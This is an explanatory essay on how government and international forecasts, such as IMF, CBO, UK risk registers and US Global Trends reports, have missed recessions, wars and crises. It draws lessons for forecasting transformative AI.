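# Why official long-range outlooks miss discontinuities, and what that implies for forecasting AI

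## What official outlooks are and what counts as missing a discontinuity

An official outlook is a government or international body's assessment of the future, such as a budget projection, a register of national risks or an intelligence report on future trends. Finance ministries use outlooks to set budgets, and defence and emergency planners use them to decide what to prepare for. Wars, pandemics and financial crises have still caught governments unprepared many times, and the same offices now have to assess how artificial intelligence will affect growth, jobs and security. It can be hard to tell whether an outlook missed an event, because outlooks contain several kinds of statement and some of them are not predictions.

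### The main kinds of outlook

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to them, publishes economic projections in its *World Economic Outlook* every spring and autumn, with shorter updates in between. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974, projects federal spending, revenue and debt ten years ahead. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the main purpose of those projections is to give Congress a benchmark for measuring what a proposed law would cost.

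The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public services, and is the public version of an internal security assessment. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, as the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains. For each, officials score the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the single severe but plausible case that planners use to size their preparations. The percentage likelihood applies only to that case, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page. So when officials put a 5–25% chance over five years on a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, the chance of a pandemic of any severity must be higher.

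Intelligence agencies produce the official outlooks with the longest horizons and the fewest firm predictions. For example, the National Intelligence Council's 2021 *Global Trends* report offered US policymakers five scenarios for 2040 and disclaimed any specific prediction.

### Projections, forecasts, baselines and scenarios

A projection under current law estimates what would happen to the budget if nobody changed the law. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, including what governments will do. The baseline is the central path in an outlook and the basis for plans and budgets. It can be either a projection or a forecast. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability.

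In January 2001 CBO projected a cumulative federal surplus of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, assuming that Congress would not change the law. CBO (2011) put the result at a cumulative deficit of $6.2 trillion, a swing of $11.8 trillion. By CBO's own estimate, which it calls very rough, new laws account for $8.5 trillion of the swing, and errors about the economy and other technical matters account for the remaining $3.3 trillion.

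That split probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The $8.5 trillion includes about $0.85 trillion, at CBO's original estimates, for the stimulus laws of 2008 and 2009 and the bank rescue, all of which Congress passed in response to a downturn missing from the 2001 projection. It also includes money for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Wars and crises affect the budget largely through the laws passed in response to them, which a current-law projection excludes by design. CBO's analysts can therefore fairly say that the projection was never a forecast, but that is little help to anyone who had planned around the surplus.

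Two baselines for the same country can also make opposite assumptions about whether temporary policies will end on schedule. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, describes a US tax deduction whose limit is $40,000 in 2025 and drops to $10,000 after 2029. CBO includes the drop in its baseline because the law schedules it. In the January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* (IMF, 2026), however, IMF staff assumed that pauses on higher tariffs would continue past their expiry dates.

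The conditions an outlook assumes also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, CBO (2026) estimated that higher tariffs would cut ten-year deficits by $3.0 trillion, based on trade policy as of 20 November 2025. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) reports that by April, court rulings and executive actions had lowered the average US tariff rate to about five percentage points below what the IMF had assumed the previous October.

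The IMF used all these kinds of statement in responding to the Middle East war in 2026. In the April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), staff dropped the word "baseline" and published a "reference forecast", conditional on a short war whose disruptions would fade by the middle of the year. They forecast global growth of 3.1% in 2026, and added an adverse scenario with growth of 2.5% and a severe one with growth of about 2%. They gave no probabilities, and wrote only that the scenarios would become more likely as the fighting went on.

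By October the IMF had returned to a baseline forecast, which assumed that the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main oil route, would reopen in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel for 2026, much nearer to the adverse scenario's $100 than to the reference forecast's $82. Yet its growth forecast is 3.1%, the same as in the reference forecast, because producers rerouted oil, pumped more elsewhere and ran down stocks. It is hard to say which of the April paths was right, because the adverse scenario's oil price roughly came true but most of the predicted damage to global growth did not follow.

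The first step in judging a projection is to identify the condition attached to it. If the condition held and the number was still far off, the forecasters made a mistake. If the condition failed, the outcome can't show whether the projection was right, and it is more useful to ask why anyone planned on that condition.

### Discontinuities and steep trends

A discontinuity is a break that takes events far off the path earlier data suggested, such as a war, a pandemic, a financial crisis or a jump in growth. There is no agreed threshold for "far", and a break can be large in one data series and small in another, so a claim that an outlook missed one needs to specify the series. The Middle East war, which began on 28 February 2026 (RTÉ, 2026), hardly shows in global growth, which the IMF forecast at 3.3% for the year in January and 3.1% in October. But growth in the Gulf collapsed. In January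 IMF staff expected growth in the Middle East and Central Asia to pick up to 3.9%. In October they expected the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by double-digit percentages.

Some surprises involve no break. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year. A planner who draws a straight line through those two points expects 3 after two years and gets 4, which looks like ordinary forecast error. After ten years the line gives 11, but the quantity has reached 1,024. The growth rate never changed, and the planner had the right data but read an exponential trend as a straight line.

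The distinction between steep trends and sudden events matters because they call for different remedies. Plotting a series on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, is enough to expose a steep trend, though it doesn't show when the trend will stop. Plotting can't reveal the date of an invasion, for which an analyst can offer at most a probability. Epidemics combine the two problems, since nobody can predict when a new virus will first infect a person, but early case counts often double at a fairly steady pace.

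Economists project in percentage growth rates, so they account for steady compound growth but can miss a change in the growth rate. Betz explains that CBO bases its long-run figure for productivity growth on a 25-year weighted average, then adds the effects of anything that departs sharply from the past 25 years. Suppose, with equal weights for simplicity, that productivity has grown 1% a year and growth suddenly rises to 3%. The average would be 1.08% after one year and 1.4% after five. Whether the projection reflects the faster growth would then depend almost entirely on whether analysts add a separate adjustment and how large they make it.

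UK officials make a related distinction between acute risks, which are discrete events, and chronic risks, which cause damage gradually over years. They classify AI as a chronic risk and assess chronic risks by a separate method, but they also ask the people responsible for each acute risk to show how AI could worsen it.

### What "transformative AI" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), introduced this definition in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. He defined the term by consequences, so a system could qualify without matching people at every mental task. The comparison with the industrial revolution is loose, and his colleague Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative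 AI”* reported that most people who came across it misunderstood what the organisation meant.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, calls on economists to study the growth, distribution and safety questions that transformative AI would raise. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the paper counts AI as transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If it grows 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years; at 3% it doubles in about 23 years, and at 5% in about 14.

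The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, described transformative AI differently when they convened a conference in September 2025. According to their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they asked participants to assume millions of AI systems at or beyond the level of the world's best minds in nearly every field. This description is about AI's abilities, which could arrive well before growth does. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back the economic effect of even unlimited machine intelligence. A forecaster could be right about AI's abilities and wrong about GDP, or the reverse, so an outlook on transformative AI has to specify which one it is about.

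### Three ways to miss

An outlook can fail its readers at three points, and the people who need to do something differently are not the same each time.

An outlook may not have mentioned the event at all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Two years later the UK government added "digital resilience failure" to its National Risk Register, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new entry as a mass CrowdStrike-style outage. The omission was only partial, because earlier editions covered some technical failures, though they had no separate entry for this kind.

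Forecasters can also miss a discontinuity they named, by giving it no weight in the baseline. In January 2026 IMF staff warned that an escalation in the Middle East could disrupt major shipping routes and raise commodity prices, but their baseline had energy prices falling by about 7% that year. In April, with the war under way, they expected a rise of 19% and pointed out that earlier editions had frequently stressed the risk. In the January update, they estimated that a fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit would take 0.4 percentage points off global growth, but they gave no figure in the passage on the Middle East.

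The IMF would have achieved little by lowering its central forecast to account for the risk of war. In April's adverse scenario, growth is about 0.9 points below the path staff would have published without a war, so a 10% chance of such a war lowers the average forecast by 0.09 points, which nearly disappears in rounding. For planners to use this risk, the IMF has to state its probability next to the baseline.

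Finally, officials may take a possible event seriously and then not act on it. In July 2004 US federal and Louisiana officials worked through an exercise, "Hurricane Pam", in which a storm flooded New Orleans. The plans it was meant to produce were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. Better forecasting would not have helped much, because officials already took the scenario seriously, which is why they had chosen it for the exercise.

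### Scoring a probability

When an outlook gives probabilities, the usual starting point for judging them is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If a region has seen a war break out in 5 of the last 50 years, the base rate is 10% a year, and a forecaster who says 40% should explain why. Base rates are hard to apply to transformative AI because there are perhaps only two comparable events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

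Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. (Some forecasting contests add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

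Now take 100 such questions, of which 20 come true. The forecaster who said 20% each time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A rival who treated these unlikely events as impossible, and said 0% each time, is right on 80 questions but has a worse average of 0.20, because each of the 20 misses adds a full point to the total.

The same arithmetic shows why one surprise does not prove a probability forecast wrong. Events given a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time, and a forecaster whose 20% events never happened would be badly calibrated. Surprises are even more likely when the list of risks is long. If a register held 87 unrelated risks, each with a 1% chance of occurring over five years, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁷, or about 58%. If one did, the public would probably see a failure of foresight, even though every probability on the list was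 correct.

A surprise still counts as evidence. If one analyst gave an event a 20% chance and another gave it 2%, its occurrence favours the first by ten to one. It refutes a forecast outright only if that forecast was exactly zero. For very rare events, though, the evidence accumulates too slowly to be much use. An official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that natural hazards and accidents once needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years to enter the UK's assessment, and no government will last long enough to check such a figure against its own record. Analysts can test their calibration only on many questions with less extreme odds. The January 2026 warning about the Middle East cannot be included in such a test because it gave no probability.

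## Checking the record on recessions and financial crises

Recessions are probably the easiest discontinuities to check forecasts against, because they happen often and economists publish growth forecasts for nearly every country at least twice a year. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares such forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, for a total of 153, or 12% of the country-years in the data. In April of the year before each recession, private forecasters expected output to fall in only 5 of the 153.

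### Growth forecasts before 153 recessions

The official forecasts in the comparison are the IMF's, from each April and October. The private ones are averages compiled by Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly surveys private-sector forecasters. A recession counts as "missed" if the forecast was for positive growth.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, private | Recessions missed, IMF | Average overestimate of growth, private (points) | Average overestimate of growth, IMF (points) |
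|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 147 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| October, year before | 139 | 136 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| April, recession year | 69 | 72 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| October, recession year | 35 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the April before a recession year, both groups expected growth of about 3% on average, but output then fell by almost 3%. By October, private forecasters had cut their growth estimates in 134 of the 153 cases, but they still expected growth in 139. Their forecast for US growth in 2009 fell from about 3% in January 2008 to about −3% over the next two years.

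Forecasters rarely predicted recessions that did not happen. In April forecasts for the following year, private forecasters predicted 13 recessions, 8 of which did not happen, and missed 148 that did.

The count of 5 out of 153 makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because a single growth figure conveys the risk of a recession poorly. If a country grows 4% in a normal year and shrinks 3% in a recession, a forecaster who knows only that recessions happen in 12% of years should publish an average of about 3.2%. One who puts the chance at 40% should publish 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2%, and An and colleagues would still count that as a miss. The average turns negative only when the chance of recession passes 57%.

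That defence is only partly convincing. If forecasters had privately seen a 40% chance of recession, their published numbers would have been well below the usual ones. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years started very close to the average for all years and began to diverge only around the middle of the year before. So April forecasts for the following year held very little information about which countries were heading for a recession.

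The 153 recessions are also not all separate tests, since 40 of them occurred in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the countries in the sample. The record improved slightly around then: private forecasters predicted none of the 70 earlier recessions by the previous April, and 5 of the 83 from 2008 onwards. But some of the later recessions continued downturns from the year before, which presumably made them easier to predict. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013.

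Forecasters also had difficulty predicting recessions that didn't follow financial crises. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, forecasts for the rest followed much the same path as those for the full set.

An and colleagues also tested whether forecasters were slow to absorb news. If forecasters took in all the news as it arrived, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. Across all years, when private forecasters cut a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. The IMF cut its forecasts by another 0.21 points. In recession years this link was too weak to distinguish from zero, though the estimates are imprecise. Forecasters seem to have revised faster once a recession was under way, but they were still late. An and colleagues suggest missing information,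 poor incentives and reluctance to accept bad news as explanations, without choosing between them.

Consulting private forecasters would have done little to correct an official outlook, because the two groups' errors had a correlation above 0.9. Private forecasters were somewhat more accurate in most countries, but that may be due to when the forecasts were made. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that the IMF was usually slightly more accurate than private forecasts from March and September, and slightly less accurate than those from April and October, which had a few more weeks of data.

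Forecasters also missed strong booms. This matters for forecasting transformative AI, because the break could be upwards. An and colleagues found 175 booms, which they defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Even in December of the boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

### Forecasts two to five years ahead

Budgets and defence plans depend on longer horizons than recession calls do. Celasun and colleagues scored the IMF's growth forecasts for 2004 to 2017 at every horizon up to five years. They found little bias for the current and next year. Growth in the median country was about 0.3 percentage points below the forecast at two years, and about 0.5 points below at three to five years. The longer forecasts were too high by more than a point in a quarter of countries. The median errors add up over five years,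 so a planner who relied on these forecasts would have expected an economy nearly 2% larger than the real one.

Celasun and colleagues then compared the IMF's forecasts with a naive rule, which predicts that a country will grow at the average rate of its recent past. The IMF was clearly more accurate for the current year, when staff already have some of the data. Three to five years ahead, the naive rule was more accurate in close to half of all countries. In advanced economies, it was already about as accurate as the IMF's spring forecast for the following year.

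Forecasts made five years ahead were also about as accurate as those made two years ahead. This suggests that IMF staff know something about the coming year or two, but that their longer forecasts mostly reflect their view of the country's trend. A planner who needs a figure for year five could reasonably compare the IMF's forecast with the historical average and ask what justifies the difference.

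These scores flatter the forecasts, because Celasun and colleagues removed the worst years before calculating them. They dropped 2009 entirely. They also dropped years in which conflict killed at least 100 people per million, and years in which output fell after a natural disaster that cost more than 3% of GDP. They regarded such outcomes as essentially unpredictable, and wanted to learn about forecasting in normal conditions. (They also report the main results with 2009 put back, and the improvement over the 1990s in forecasts for advanced economies then largely disappears.)

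That is a sensible choice for improving a model, but it removes most of the discontinuities. It also fails to separate the timing of collapses, which nobody could have predicted years ahead, from their frequency, which was known. Celasun and colleagues cite an IMF count of 58 episodes since the mid-1990s in which a country's output per person fell by 20% or more, and the IMF staff who made the count described such collapses as not rare. Since collapses are more common than equally large booms, a forecast of the most likely path will tend to run above the average outcome. But longer-horizon forecasts were still too optimistic when the bad years were excluded, so this skew can't be the whole explanation.

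Some of the remaining error may come from assuming that economies return to normal. For about a third of advanced economies, IMF staff systematically overpredicted growth when they thought the economy had spare capacity, possibly because they expected it to catch up within the forecast period. Their forecasts were also too high in the crisis and too low in the recovery, so they seem to have overcorrected after 2009.

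### The IMF's warnings before 2008

Growth figures alone can't show whether anyone inside an institution had considered the event beforehand. The record is better for the 2008 crisis because the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) reviewed internal documents and interviewed staff and officials. The IEO's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines whether staff had identified the weaknesses behind the crisis and told member countries about them. It does not assess whether the IMF had predicted the crisis, because the evaluators considered crises inherently unpredictable.

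Staff had identified many of the risks, mostly in the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which the IMF publishes alongside the *World Economic Outlook*. At various times they warned that investors had grown complacent, that credit risk was moving out of banks in ways that could threaten stability, and that complex instruments could become hard to sell. But they did not estimate how large the losses might be, and their overall account was reassuring. The main outlook did not include these risks. In April 2007, a few months before the financial turmoil began, the *World Economic Outlook* predicted strong growth and described global risks as lower than they had been the previous September.

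The two publications had different readers even inside the IMF. In a staff survey, almost half of respondents from the departments that deal with individual countries said they rarely or never used the financial report.

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned at a Federal Reserve conference that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full liquidity crisis. He repeated the argument elsewhere, and the IMF put his speech on its website. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) found no sign that his warning, despite his seniority, affected the work programme or later outlooks. Staff most often explained this by saying that colleagues thought the event improbable, but nobody seems to have estimated its probability.

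Most of what happened in 2008 therefore counts as a risk that staff named but gave no weight. The IMF warned most strongly about a different crisis, in which investors would abandon the dollar and US interest rates would jump. In the actual crisis, investors bought dollars for safety and interest rates fell to new lows.

In April 2008 IMF staff estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some advanced economies called the estimate alarmist. By that summer the IMF was publicly more confident that the crisis was under control.

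Iceland's weakness was easy to see. Its banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, too large for the state to realistically rescue. IMF staff noted the size in their 2007 report but did not treat it as a key vulnerability. They worried more about overheating and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". One member of the IMF's board objected that Iceland was essentially operating as a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After that review, the IMF had no mission chief for Iceland for about six months. In August 2008 staff issued two reports, one fairly reassuring about the banks and the other warning of severe financial strain.

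### The Vulnerability Exercise and the problem of hindsight

In 2001, after a run of crises in emerging markets, the IMF launched the Vulnerability Exercise, in which several departments jointly looked for signs that a country was heading for a crisis. Using data from September 2007, staff rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. That is a good result, but "medium or high" is a generous criterion, and the result would be more informative with a count of the countries that got the same rating and had no crisis.

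The exercise left out advanced economies. Some senior staff and board members had proposed including them as early as 2003–04, and the evaluators could not fully establish why the IMF had not done so. Some senior staff told the evaluators it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments.

In 2009 the IMF introduced a version for advanced economies. When staff ran it on data available in 2006, it put the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. The evaluators cautioned that staff had designed this version with hindsight. By 2009 staff knew which countries had had crises and roughly why, so it was easy to choose indicators that picked them out. A fair test would fix the indicators first, then count both hits and false alarms in the years that followed.

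So the 2009 result is weak evidence that the IMF could have seen the crisis coming. A stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, is that the IMF excluded advanced economies from its main search for crises. Several of these economies had recently been through serious financial crises, so the base rate was clearly not zero.

### Causes and reforms

The evaluators sorted the causes into four groups, and acknowledged that their view of which mattered most was subjective.

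The evaluators mainly blamed weak analysis. IMF staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists who mostly believed that markets would discipline themselves and that crises did not happen in advanced economies. They deferred to the US and UK authorities, who had more data and large staffs. Their preferred models included finance only in rudimentary form, and their stress tests typically missed liquidity shocks and knock-on effects. Missing data was a smaller problem, since staff produced the $1 trillion estimate in 2008 without any new access to data.

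The second group was organisational. Departments did not share what they knew, and reviewers from other departments usually saw a draft too late to change its message.

Internal governance, by which the evaluators meant incentives and management, came third. Several senior staff said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. Managers and country teams also changed too often to follow a concern through.

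The fourth group was political constraints, which the evaluators thought mattered least, with the possible exception of self-censorship. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States to change their message, although officials in some other large economies did press them to soften criticism. But the US government declined repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 for a full IMF assessment of its financial system.

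This diagnosis does not easily explain the record of private forecasters. Banks and research firms missed recessions at almost exactly the same rate as the IMF, though they did not have its departments, board or member governments to please. This suggests that, at least for the growth forecasts, the main causes were ones the whole profession shared, such as models and beliefs. The institutional causes probably do more to explain why warnings that already existed inside the IMF had no effect.

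By 2011 the IMF had brought advanced economies into the Vulnerability Exercise and started an Early Warning Exercise. It had also increased research on links between finance and the wider economy, begun reporting on how trouble in large economies spreads, and made financial stability assessments compulsory for the 25 most important financial centres. The evaluators welcomed these changes but pointed out that the IMF had called for similar steps after earlier crises, then failed to carry out some and been disappointed by the results of others. They also recommended that the IMF create a risk unit reporting directly to management and err more often on the side of emphasising risks. Emphasising risks more often would mean more false alarms, which member governments would have to tolerate.

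### How the IMF revised its forecasts in 2026

The IMF was more careful about the war in the Middle East, naming the risk in January and publishing two worse scenarios in April. Staff had been about to raise their forecast for global growth in 2026 to 3.4%, but cut it to 3.1% instead. They made much larger cuts near the fighting, lowering the forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia from 3.9% to 1.9% and Iran's by 7.2 points to −6.1%.

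All this assumed a short war. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, was already warning that events might be moving towards the adverse scenario, Muscat Daily reported.

In July staff moved the recovery back, now assuming that the Strait of Hormuz would begin to reopen in the middle of that month and return to prewar conditions by March 2027, according to The News' *IMF edges 2026 global growth forecast lower to 3pc*. By October the strait was still closed, and they had moved its reopening to March. The forecast for the region had fallen again, from 1.9% growth to a contraction. This resembles the step-by-step cuts that An and colleagues found before recessions, though a single war can't establish a pattern. It may also be unfair to blame the forecasters, since they had no good way to know when the fighting would end.

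The global growth forecast barely moved through all of this. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put it at 3.0%, against 3.1% in April and October. Strong demand for AI equipment was offsetting part of the war's damage, but in different countries from those the war had hurt. In October IMF staff calculated that 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth, compared with 54 in April, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

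As the damage has grown, IMF staff have forecast a larger rebound. In January they expected the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to grow 4.0% in 2027. They raised that forecast to 4.6% in April and 6.3% in October, so it now depends more on the strait reopening on time.

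## Checking the record on wars and political upheavals

Forecasts of wars and political upheavals are harder to check than forecasts of recessions, because the events are rarer and governments seldom publish predictions of them. The best public record is *Global Trends*, a series from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the head of US intelligence. The Council published seven editions between 1997 and 2021, each looking 13 to 19 years ahead. Its *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes the series as intended for policymakers early in each administration. The target years of the first four editions have passed.

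### The 1997 edition and the world of 2010

The Council deliberately left discontinuities out of the first edition, *Global Trends 2010* (1997). It explained that it had not set out to "forecast" surprises, because sharp breaks with the past are rare, and that it would instead present the most likely results of gradual change. Participants in the conferences behind the edition had discussed alternative scenarios, but the Council chose not to publish an extensive list of them.

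Many of its judgments about gradual change held up. It expected a world population of just over 7 billion by 2010, with about half living in cities, and both figures were roughly right. It also expected Mexico's ruling party to lose its dominance, which happened at the 2000 election, and the succession to Nelson Mandela in South Africa to go smoothly.

The Council's worst error was predicting a discontinuity that did not happen. It wrote, without qualification, that over the next 15 years North Korea would be transformed and military tension on the peninsula would end. North Korea instead tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and shelled a South Korean island in 2010. Testimony in *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) likewise describes North Korea as "probably terminal". That was a reasonable guess about a country in famine that had lost its Soviet patron. But the Council gave planners no probability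 and did not describe what would follow if the regime survived.

The Council also predicted that Saddam Hussein would be gone from Iraq by 2010. He was, because a US-led invasion removed him in 2003. The Council had not mentioned an invasion as a possibility, so planners who relied on its prediction would have prepared for a change of government but not for a war.

The Council projected that real income per person would grow by more than 2% a year until 2010, and that Southeast Asia would stay among the fastest-growing regions. In November 1997 it reissued the study for the public and wrote that the year's economic trends supported its analysis. By then Thailand's currency had collapsed and Indonesia had turned to the IMF for help. In the next edition the Council admitted that it had not foreseen the financial crisis of 1997–98. It had, however, judged that Indonesia was likely to have the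 most difficult change of leader in Southeast Asia, and President Suharto fell from power in May 1998.

### The edition published before September 2001

In 1997 the National Intelligence Council wrote that no country, ideology or movement would emerge on a global scale to threaten US interests by 2010. The Council took terrorism more seriously in *Global Trends 2015* (2000), which it published nine months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected transnational terrorist networks to become more diverse, and judged groups based in the Middle East and Southwest Asia most likely to threaten the United States. It also expected tactics "designed to achieve mass casualties", and warned that adversaries would look for ways to attack the US homeland, where transport was one of the vulnerable systems.

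The CIA later gathered these passages on one web page, *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts*. They look more like a warning of the September 2001 attacks there than in the original, where they are scattered through a long study. The Council expected terrorists to keep attacking US military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and increasingly US companies and citizens too. It thought attacks on infrastructure at home would gradually shift from conventional weapons to computer networks. It gave no probability for a mass-casualty attack inside the United States.

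The National Intelligence Council listed eight more extreme possibilities in a box headed "Significant Discontinuities", just before the appendix. It explained there that it considered the trends in the body of the study most likely. The eight included an international terrorist coalition with access to weapons of mass destruction, and violent upheaval in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

Egypt's president fell in 2011, though the Jordanian and Saudi monarchies survived. In a different passage, the Council had suggested that the sudden rise of a "Web-connected opposition" could change the course of a Middle Eastern country, which describes well what happened in Tunisia and Egypt. But the same box included an alliance of China, India and Russia against Western influence and the collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe, neither of which had happened by 2015. The Council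 had named both mass-casualty terrorism and Arab uprisings, but it failed to give them any usable weight, so a reader in 2000 could not have known which entries to prepare for.

It came closest to stating a probability on East Asia, where it gave a "better-than-even chance" of episodes of military confrontation and conflict within 15 years. North Korea's shelling in 2010 was enough to make this forecast correct. But the forecast covered anything from a naval skirmish to a war between China and Japan, so getting it right shows little skill.

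The Council had fairly high confidence in its population projections because it based them on existing trends. Its global figure for 2015, 7.2 billion, was close. But even demographic trends can change within 15 years. The Council also reported a projection that AIDS would cut South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million. By 2015 about 55 million people lived there, partly because antiretroviral drugs had become widely available.

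### What the 2004 edition got right and wrong about 2020

The third edition of the National Intelligence Council's long-range outlook, *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), looked ahead to 2020. It described the limited likelihood of great-power conflict as one reason for optimism, and no such war broke out in the period. At the start of 2020, Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* compared the edition with events. The Council had anticipated growing antagonism between the United States and China, strained US alliances and a crisis over North Korean missiles able to reach America. It had also predicted a populist reaction to globalisation, but mainly in developing countries in Latin America and Asia.

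It wrongly forecast a Palestinian state and overestimated India's importance relative to China's. It listed globalisation as "largely irreversible" in a table of relative certainties, although it said elsewhere that a pandemic or a major terrorist attack could slow or stop globalisation. An analyst who can name an event that would reverse a trend should probably estimate how likely that event is before calling the trend a relative certainty.

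Part of this scorecard depends on whether fictional scenarios count as predictions. One of the Council's scenarios was the diary of an imaginary UN secretary-general, who complains in 2020 about "America Firster" groups. Defense One counted that as a success, but counted a military clash over Taiwan, also from a scenario, as a mistake. If scenarios are not predictions, neither should affect the score.

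The same problem arises with the edition's most famous scenario, in which a new caliphate attracts followers online and in ungoverned parts of the Muslim world. The Islamic State group declared a caliphate in 2014, though the scenario's founder was a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to approach him. The resemblance is impressive, but the Council gave the scenario no probability, so it can't count as a forecast. It may still have been useful if it led officials to prepare for such a movement, but comparing it with events can't show whether it did.

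### The Council's review of its own record

Before writing *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the fifth edition of its outlook, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four. *Global Trends 2030* summarizes the review and describes it as positive overall. The reviewers found that the Council had usually been right about the direction of change but tended to underestimate its speed, most clearly in the case of China's growing power. This fault differs from failing to name an event, because planners who trust such an outlook prepare for the right thing but do so too late.

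The reviewers also asked for more discussion of crises and discontinuities. They thought even the word "trends" in the titles suggested continuity, though they partly exempted the 2008 edition, *Global Trends 2025*, because it warned strongly of likely shocks. They recommended a framework for relating trends to crises, and more war games exploring how countries might react to one another at a tipping point. According to the version on the project's blog, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, they also wanted more attention to ideology and to how other powers would respond if the United States declined or reasserted itself. The Council had tended to take America's central role for granted.

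One of the successes that the reviewers credited to the Council was the direction of Russia's power, which they summed up as "Russia down". Two years later Russia annexed Crimea. The Council had expected Russian weakness in edition after edition:

| Edition | Target year | Judgment about Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2010 | Economically weak through 2010 and beyond, and too weak to project military force past its close neighbours |
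| 2000 | 2015 | Most likely weak internally, and unable to project significant conventional military power |
| 2004 | 2020 | Moscow's reasserting control over former Soviet states "seems improbable" |
| 2012 | 2030 | Economy likely to continue its slow relative decline |

Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, took Crimea in 2014, began an air campaign in Syria in 2015 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The 1997 edition holds up best against these events. In it, the Council wrote that Russian nationalism would most likely lead to attempts to rebuild a sphere of influence over immediate neighbours. But the Council also argued that Russia's capabilities would matter more than its leaders' aims, and the later editions probably went wrong in the same way. A country in relative decline can still be strong enough to attack a weaker neighbour, and its leaders may feel more pressure to attack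 if they expect to be weaker later.

After the review, the National Intelligence Council gave more space to discontinuities. In 2012 it presented four alternative worlds and a list of disruptive "black swans", and the next edition used imagined headlines from the future to illustrate possible breaks. By 2021 it was offering five scenarios without a specific prediction. These changes made the series less likely to leave a major event unnamed, but almost impossible to score, because no outcome could contradict a set of scenarios without probabilities. Readers could at least check the flat 1997 statement about North Korea and see that it was badly wrong.

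### The end of the series

In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote *Global Trends*, and cancelled the 2025 edition. In its *Fact Sheet*, her office (ODNI) accused officials of using the group to push a partisan agenda. It said Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the new edition and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote political views that ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The closure was part of a plan to shrink ODNI by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year, but ODNI did not publish a separate savings figure for the group.

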